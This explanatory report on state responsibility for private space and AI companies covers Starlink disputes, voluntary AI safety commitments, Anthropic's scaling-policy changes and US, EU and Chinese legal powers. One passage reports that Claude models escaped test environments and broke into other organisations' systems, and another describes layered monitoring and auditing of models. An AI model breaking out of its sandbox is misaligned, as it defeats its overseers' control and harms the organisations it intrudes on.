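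Both close approaches are well documented. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) compares the two governments' accounts with an analysis of public orbital data by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell. On 1 July 2021 China's space station moved to avoid a Starlink satellite that had descended from about 555 kilometres to 382. On 21 October it moved again to avoid another that was climbing through its altitude. McDowell calculated that each satellite would otherwise have passed within about a kilometre of the station. The July satellite also seems to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre, but the October satellite does not seem to have made one.

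The danger is disputed. The US reply, the United Nations' *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022), stated that the military's Space Command had found no significant probability of a collision in either case, and so had sent no emergency warning. NASA draws an imaginary box around the International Space Station, 4 kilometres deep and 50 kilometres on each side, and considers what to do about any object expected to pass through it. A pass within a kilometre would fall well inside such a box, but this does not refute the US reply, because an object can enter the box and still be very unlikely to hit anything. The United States did not publish the threshold it had used for a significant probability.

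The governments also disagree about whether China tried to make contact. A Chinese spokesman said officials had emailed the American side several times without an answer. In its note, the US said it knew of no such attempt before the complaint. Space Command told Breaking Defense in late February 2022 that it was still waiting for information from China about the two incidents.

The United States affirmed its support for regulating private space activity and defended SpaceX's satellites with calculations by the US military, rather than disclaiming responsibility because the company was private. This is how a government should behave under Article VI, but nobody could make the United States change its view. The UN's space office has no official role in mediating such disputes (SpaceWatch.Global, 2022).

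The US government could have directed SpaceX in advance, for instance by requiring Starlink satellites to keep a minimum distance from crewed stations as a condition of the licence. There is no public evidence that the government directed either satellite at the time. Starlink satellites plan most avoidance manoeuvres themselves, using tracking data from the US military, while SpaceX staff oversee the system. A SpaceX vice president said in November 2021 that the company gave the State Department information about close approaches, "but I don't know what happens after."

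In December 2025, the complaint came from SpaceX instead. The company said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had come within 200 metres of one of its own, and it criticised operators that do not share their satellites' expected paths, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites*. Business Remarks' *China Flags National Security Concerns Over Starlink Satellites* reports that a Chinese diplomat told an informal meeting of the UN Security Council that governments are responsible for harmful commercial activities in space. The diplomat was criticising Starlink, but the same principle applies to China's own commercial operators.

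### Iran's complaint about unauthorised service

Iran has never licensed Starlink, but people have smuggled terminals into the country and use them to get around government censorship. Under the Radio Regulations, a terminal may transmit only with permission from the country where it is located. In March 2023 the Radio Regulations Board, a twelve-member panel at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), considered Iran's complaint about the terminals.

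The board's decisions appear in ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*. Iranian tests showed that a terminal inside the country could connect to the internet. SpaceX disabled the terminals that Iran identified, but others kept working. The US and Norwegian governments argued that checking the location of every terminal was not feasible. The board was not convinced, because users in Iran had received a warning message in English and Persian, so the system could apparently detect their location. Starlink had also recently found and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area.

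Norway was involved because it had filed Starlink's frequencies with the ITU on behalf of itself and the United States, which made it hard to decide which government had to act. At first the board asked both countries to have the terminals disabled. In late 2025 it concluded that the United States, as an "associated administration" on Norway's filing, had no obligations under the Radio Regulations. In March 2026 it noted that the United States had filed frequencies for other satellites supporting Starlink, and again made demands of both countries.

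At the same March meeting, the board found that Norway was violating the rules but concluded that it had no power to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. Neither Norway nor the United States replied before the next meeting, in July, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). The board repeated its requests and will take the problem to the 2027 world radio conference, where governments can change the rules. Tech Policy Press reports that Iran, later joined by Russia, had already got unauthorised satellite services onto that conference's agenda.

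Starlink terminals work in Iran without a licence, and the board's finding that SpaceX can disable them is convincing. The legal duty to disable them is disputed. Norway told the board that it would not order its operator to act without an explicit requirement in the rules, and the United States argued that the board was exceeding its mandate.

SpaceX acted in line with US policy. In September 2022, during an earlier wave of protests, the US Treasury widened the exceptions to its sanctions so that companies could help Iranians get online, and Musk announced that he was activating Starlink. In a letter to the ITU in January 2026, an Iranian diplomat claimed that "terrorist groups" had used the terminals during recent protests, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). Iran has a strong case under the radio rules, even though it is using them to keep its people offline, and the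 US government has little wish to help Iran enforce them.

### Coverage in the war in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine in February 2022, hours after a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for it, and the country's army came to depend on the service. That September, Ukraine wanted coverage extended to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk has acknowledged refusing. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later accepted that there had been no coverage to switch off.

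Musk said he had not wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He later said that US sanctions prevented the company from providing service in Crimea without government approval. He also said he would have obeyed an order from the president, but none came. If this account is right, the US government could have made the decision but left it to the company.

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had told engineers to cut Starlink service in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

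The US government gained more influence as a customer. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave it a way to secure coverage without issuing orders.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was of little use to Ukraine, because no rule of space law requires a company to provide internet service to an army. Russia objected to the service Ukraine did receive, and in 2022 one of its diplomats warned that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. A company's decision about coverage can affect a war without breaking any rule that its government would have to answer for.

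### A rule like Article VI for AI

Klyman and Piliero argued in 2024 that states should answer for their AI companies, using the Outer Space Treaty as their model. Under such a rule, a government could not dismiss a complaint by saying that a developer had acted alone, an excuse that the ordinary rules of attribution in international law largely allow.

The excuse may not be the main obstacle, though. The United States did not rely on it when China complained about Starlink, and in the Iranian case the US government disputed the obligation itself. The responsible governments could probably have directed SpaceX in both disputes, but nobody could force them to. A government that wants its AI companies to win a race might be just as reluctant to direct them.

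A treaty that makes states responsible for their companies' conduct also needs rules about that conduct. An AI treaty that copied only Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would make the United States responsible for OpenAI's breaches of international law, but there might be very few of them. If the treaty also banned training runs above a certain size without independent safety tests, an untested run of that size by OpenAI would put the United States in breach.

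The government would then need a licensing requirement to enforce the ban. The FCC could punish Swarm because American law already required permission to operate a satellite, but no federal law requires permission to train a frontier model. The requirement would also have to cover training abroad, since a developer refused a licence at home might rent a data centre in another country, much as Swarm used an Indian rocket.

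States would also have to agree on which of them is responsible for a developer that works in several countries. Under the Liability Convention's approach, a victim's government could claim compensation from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves. This protects victims but does not settle who supervises the developer. Norway and the United States had no clear division of duties when Iran complained about Starlink. The treaty could make the company's home state responsible for licensing it and the host state responsible for reporting large training runs.

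Tracing harm would probably be the hardest part. A satellite has an owner and a known orbit, and investigators can often identify its debris. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, investigators might never learn which one. The criminals could also have modified a model that anyone can download. Even if investigators identified the model, governments would have to decide how much of the damage the developer caused and how much the criminals caused.

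Lawyers have been wary of extending the Liability Convention's approach to other industries. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on compensation for cross-border damage from hazardous activities place liability primarily on the operator instead of the state. The judges in the 2011 seabed case also declined to make a sponsoring state pay whatever its company could not. Governments have reason to prefer limited liability, because a private business could cause far more damage than it pays in taxes.

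The same objection applies to AI, and more strongly if the damage could be catastrophic. A treaty could make states responsible for licensing and supervising developers, as Article VI does for space companies, without making them pay for every accident. Insurance or a compensation fund would still be a poor remedy for a disaster that killed huge numbers of people, so most of the treaty's value would have to come from supervision before developers trained or released a model.

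## International commitments addressed directly to AI companies

Governments and international bodies can also ask companies for promises without passing a law. These promises are soft law, meaning written norms that carry no legal obligation. A company can make such a promise without waiting for a legislature and can usually drop it as quickly.

### The older norms for multinational companies

In 2003 a group of UN human rights experts approved draft norms that would have put duties directly on companies, but governments declined to adopt them. The UN then asked John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to look for an approach that both states and businesses would accept. His work led to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011.

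The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights leave the legal duty to protect human rights with states. Companies have a "responsibility to respect" those rights, which is a social expectation. They should look for harm that their business causes or contributes to, act to prevent it, report on what they did and help the victims. Nobody rules on complaints, though a UN working group of five experts can write to a company or its government about an alleged abuse. The group cannot order either to do anything.

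The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises date from 1976. About 50 governments, including the United States but not China, recommend them to companies operating in or from their territory, but the companies don't sign them. The guidelines cover human rights, bribery, tax, the environment and, more explicitly since 2023, the development and use of technology. Each government must set up a national contact point, an office that hears complaints.

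Trade unions, campaign groups and people who say a company has harmed them can complain. The office decides whether the case deserves a closer look and, if so, offers mediation. If the company refuses or the talks fail, the office publishes a statement, and in some countries it also states whether the company broke the guidelines. The office cannot fine the company or make it hand over evidence.

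Mediation sometimes works. In 2013 the conservation group WWF complained to the British contact point about SOCO, an oil company exploring in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo. SOCO agreed to stop the following year. A complaint about software was less successful. Privacy International and other groups alleged that a British company, Gamma International, had supplied Bahrain with spyware that was used against activists. The contact point criticised Gamma's human rights policies but could not establish whether the company had made the sale.

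OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, examined 250 complaints that communities, individuals and non-governmental organisations filed between 2000 and 2015. Only about 14 per cent led to any kind of remedy. The network's members bring many of these complaints, so it may judge the results harshly, but the figure is low even allowing for that.

### From Hiroshima to the White House

Since 2023, governments and industry bodies have produced at least five sets of commitments for AI developers. None carries a legal penalty.

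| Commitments | Companies | Main promises | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | No signatories | Test models, disclose their limits, protect them from theft | Answers to a questionnaire, published by the OECD |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Set limits on severe risks and stop if a model would exceed them | A public safety framework by February 2025 |
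| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 at first, all Chinese | Create safety teams, test models, secure data | A general promise of transparency |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | International and Indian developers | Study how people use AI, test models in more languages | Anonymised usage data |
| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Monitor models and have insiders and outsiders check the controls | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |

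The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote the Hiroshima code in about five months. In February 2025, the OECD added a reporting system in which companies describe how they apply the code. The OECD publishes their answers without verifying them. Thirteen companies promised to take part from the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and xAI were not among them.

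The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise of the five, which is not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep severe risks below set thresholds. The signatories also came from more countries than those of the other pledges, among them the United States, China, France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider decides whether a model has crossed one.

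In China, an industry alliance closely linked to the industry ministry organised the commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the first to sign. The text has much in common with the Seoul commitments but contains no promise to stop. Its lack of legal force may matter less in China, where the government can turn a request into an order more easily than the US government can.

The 2026 summit in India asked companies for much less than the Seoul summit had. It sought data on how people use AI and better tests in languages such as Hindi or Tamil, which would be useful but would not restrict the training of a dangerous model.

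### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six American companies signed a White House document on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is between the US government and the six companies, so no other state has any say in whether they keep it.

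The document sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

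Recent incidents prompted the language on break-ins. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

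The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. But the promises remain voluntary, and no deadline applies to the audits themselves (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

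The choice of auditor is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the concern is reasonable. A company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one, as shipowners can with classification societies. Ships also face port inspections, but AI audits have no similar second check.

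### How well companies keep their promises

The Biden administration had earlier, in 2023, obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as outside testing and protection against theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies against these commitments, using a detailed rubric and only public information.

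The 16 companies scored about 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Scores were lowest for securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company could protect its model weights well, say nothing about it and receive no credit for it. But undisclosed compliance has limited value for an international agreement, because a government deciding whether to restrain its own companies needs evidence that foreign companies are restraining themselves.

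Anthropic and 11 other companies had adopted safety frameworks by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At least eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments therefore still lacked a framework a year after the deadline for publishing one.

The existing frameworks are incomplete. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall reflects practices that at least one competitor had already adopted. The study graded written plans and did not assess whether companies followed them.

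Vague wording also makes breaches hard to establish. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. The commitments require transparency but set no date for publishing test results, and no body exists to settle the dispute.

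### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In it, Anthropic committed to pause training and release if a model became too capable for the safeguards the company had ready. The company removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. It says the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective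 regulation, Firstpost reported.

Williams and Freund describe a second flaw in the old policy. Once Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to make the declaration. Any treaty that relies on developers to report their own models' abilities would create the same incentive.

The promise had also been weaker than many people believed. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second, from 2024, also allowed it to do so if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

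Anthropic kept its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety and delay until it does.
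- If a single competitor finds a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise works like an arms control agreement, in which each side accepts a limit because the others do. But Anthropic concedes that it will often not know whether the conditions apply. A company has no right to inspect its competitors. States could give that right to an international body, or at least exchange reliable reports from their own regulators.

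Critics saw the change as a retreat, and thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, then decided that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their policies without becoming more transparent.

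Even if Anthropic's motives were good, a foreign government could not have relied on the original promise, because the company could withdraw it without anyone's permission. Anthropic then issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026. A state can leave most treaties too, but it usually has to give notice, and it cannot rewrite the text by itself.

### A delay of six weeks

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended). Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

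The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of the industry and could be far off, but a small effect is plausible because competitors kept training and Anthropic's researchers kept working.

The estimate supports Anthropic's argument in February that one company can do little about the total risk. But the delay shows that a leading developer can stop a major training run for several weeks. Competition made the company unwilling to promise a pause in advance, but it did not make every pause impossible.

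### The antitrust problem

If one company's restraint achieves too little, several could agree to slow down together, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule agreements between competitors to limit output illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. Customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

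On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks difficult to prove on the reported facts, because the plaintiffs need to show an agreement, and several executives expressing the same opinion is weak evidence of one. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation.

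A real pact to stop training would be much harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied, in effect, that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. AI developers defending a joint pause would have to make a very similar argument.

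Shared testing standards carry less antitrust risk, because courts normally weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. The Joint Commitment asks the signatories to meet regularly to develop such standards. The government is unlikely to object, since the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). But customers could still sue even if the government approves a meeting, and the next administration might take another view.

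Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law poses the greatest risk to private agreements that would restrict AI development most. Companies can safely promise to hire auditors, but they could face an antitrust case if they promised each other not to train a larger model. Legislation would remove much of this risk, because companies that separately obey a legal limit are not conspiring. A treaty on frontier AI that states implement through their own laws could therefore permit a joint slowdown that the companies could not safely arrange among themselves.

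### When voluntary norms become law

Defenders of soft law argue that it arrives sooner, can go into more detail and prepares the way for binding rules. It is certainly quicker. The G7 took five months to produce its code, while states took more than two years just to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules. Flexibility also helps when nobody knows how to write the rule. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a legislature would be no better able to.

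Soft law has led to hard law in some cases but not others. It did so for pesticides, after the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code for governments and manufacturers in 1985. In 1989 the code gained a procedure that let countries refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals. States turned that procedure into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998, and it took effect in 2004.

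The World Health Organization's non-binding 1981 code on marketing baby milk also addressed manufacturers directly. By 2022, 144 of the organisation's 194 member states had put at least part of it into law, but the laws of only 32 matched it closely.

The UN Guiding Principles inspired a French law in 2017 and a European Union directive in 2024 that requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains. After businesses complained, EU negotiators agreed in 2025 to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees, up from 1,000. Companies may oppose making a principle legally binding even if they accepted it as a recommendation.

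AI frameworks became law much faster. Williams and Freund count California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the rules that drew on them. California's law came only two years after Anthropic's first policy, but it lets companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its statutory obligations, so it can change its wider voluntary promises without affecting those obligations.

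In each of these cases, legislators had their own reasons to act. Countries that imported pesticides wanted control over what entered their ports, and California wanted to regulate AI while Congress did not. The White House commitment lacks that kind of support at the federal level. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes the pact as a stopgap in its absence. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the pact as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. People who hold that view see the voluntary promise as the alternative to a law, and they will have less reason to support one if the promise appears to be working.

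## The legal powers governments hold over AI developers

The United States, the European Union and China all let companies train frontier models without getting permission first. The EU can order a dangerous model off its market, and China decides which AI services its public may use. The US federal government has strong powers over chip exports and military purchases, but few over the models themselves. The table shows which of the steps a treaty needs were in place for frontier AI at the end of 2026.

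| Step | US federal law | US state law | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | None specific to frontier AI | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | AI Act | Rules on public AI services, but no general AI law |
| Licence | Only for exporting advanced chips | None, but New York registers large developers | None, but developers must notify the Commission of the largest models | Registration before a public launch |
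| Declaration | None | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Technical documents and incident reports | Security assessment and algorithm filing |
| Inspection | None | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Regulators can demand details of training data and algorithms |
| Power to stop | Emergency powers, untested on AI training | None over training | Can order a model off the EU market | Can suspend a service |
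| Penalty | For breaking export rules | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines, suspension or prosecution |

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

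New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has already opened registration for large developers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

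A treaty could use the declarations made under these laws and, in Illinois, the check on those declarations. But Congress can override state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Another government would therefore have little reason to rely on these laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major federal proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

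- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

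The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty on training would need, because approval at release is too late to stop a thief from stealing a model or a company from using it internally. But the Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Chip controls and emergency powers

The Commerce Department can refuse a licence to export advanced chips, and since October 2022 it has used this power to restrict sales to China. Chinese developers got around the rules partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it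 loses all access to rented chips abroad.

Export controls on chips give the US government real influence over foreign AI developers but almost none over American ones, which need no export licence to buy chips at home. The government could already block chip sales to a company in Abu Dhabi, for example, but it would need a new law to block domestic sales to an American developer.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used this second power in an executive order, which Trump later revoked, requiring companies to report large training runs. A president can therefore obtain declarations from AI developers without a new statute. The Act does not clearly allow the government to forbid a training run.

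The courts can also limit emergency powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

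These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

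The EU AI Act applies to American companies because they sell in Europe, much as port states apply safety rules to foreign ships. But most of its duties apply only once a developer puts a model on the EU market, and it exempts earlier research and development, as well as AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own use in California might have few duties under the Act, and the Commission could not stop the company from training another.

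### How far Beijing's control reaches

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under an official standard, developers should test their models on thousands of questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of those it should not answer. Much of the testing covers political content, discrimination and privacy, so it would do little to detect whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China.

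In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreign customers through a website or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The controls would let the government restrict where companies send model weights, but would not cover what they train within China.

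The Chinese state has other ways to influence companies. The law requires firms to provide for Communist Party organisations among their staff, and a 2017 law requires every organisation to help with intelligence work. Officials can also punish a company that ignores informal advice. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York although regulators had urged it to wait. Within days, regulators ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion.

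Such pressure has limits. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the attempt failed for technical reasons and the company went back to Nvidia's. Didi and DeepSeek are only two cases, but they suggest that Beijing can stop a company's activity more reliably than it can direct its engineering. A treaty that limited training would depend mostly on the power to stop companies. These cases do not show whether Beijing would use that power against its own developers for the sake of a treaty.

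### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has had one long public dispute about its authority over a frontier developer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the dispute began.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for purposes it denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

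In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two exclusions, for autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. According to a Pentagon official, Anthropic suggested at a meeting in December that the military could call for permission when it needed an exception.

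Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

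After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. On 4 March, the day the company received its notice, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei wrote to him that they were "very close" to a deal.

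### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, and argued instead that the company might supply a corrupted update.

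Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and her ruling did not stop the government from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

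The ruling left the second designation in place. On 3 September a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 statute in this case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and does not mention an adversary. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so the limits Anthropic builds into Claude were enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court responded to the point that Anthropic has no remote switch by reasoning that the company shapes each new version through training and the military cannot keep using old versions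 forever.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also cited times when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

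Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deceptive sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings differ more on the government's motive than on the statutes. The appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while she found that it acted because of the company's public statements. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's finding because it was about the contract, but his ban on unrelated business is much harder to explain as a response to the contract dispute.

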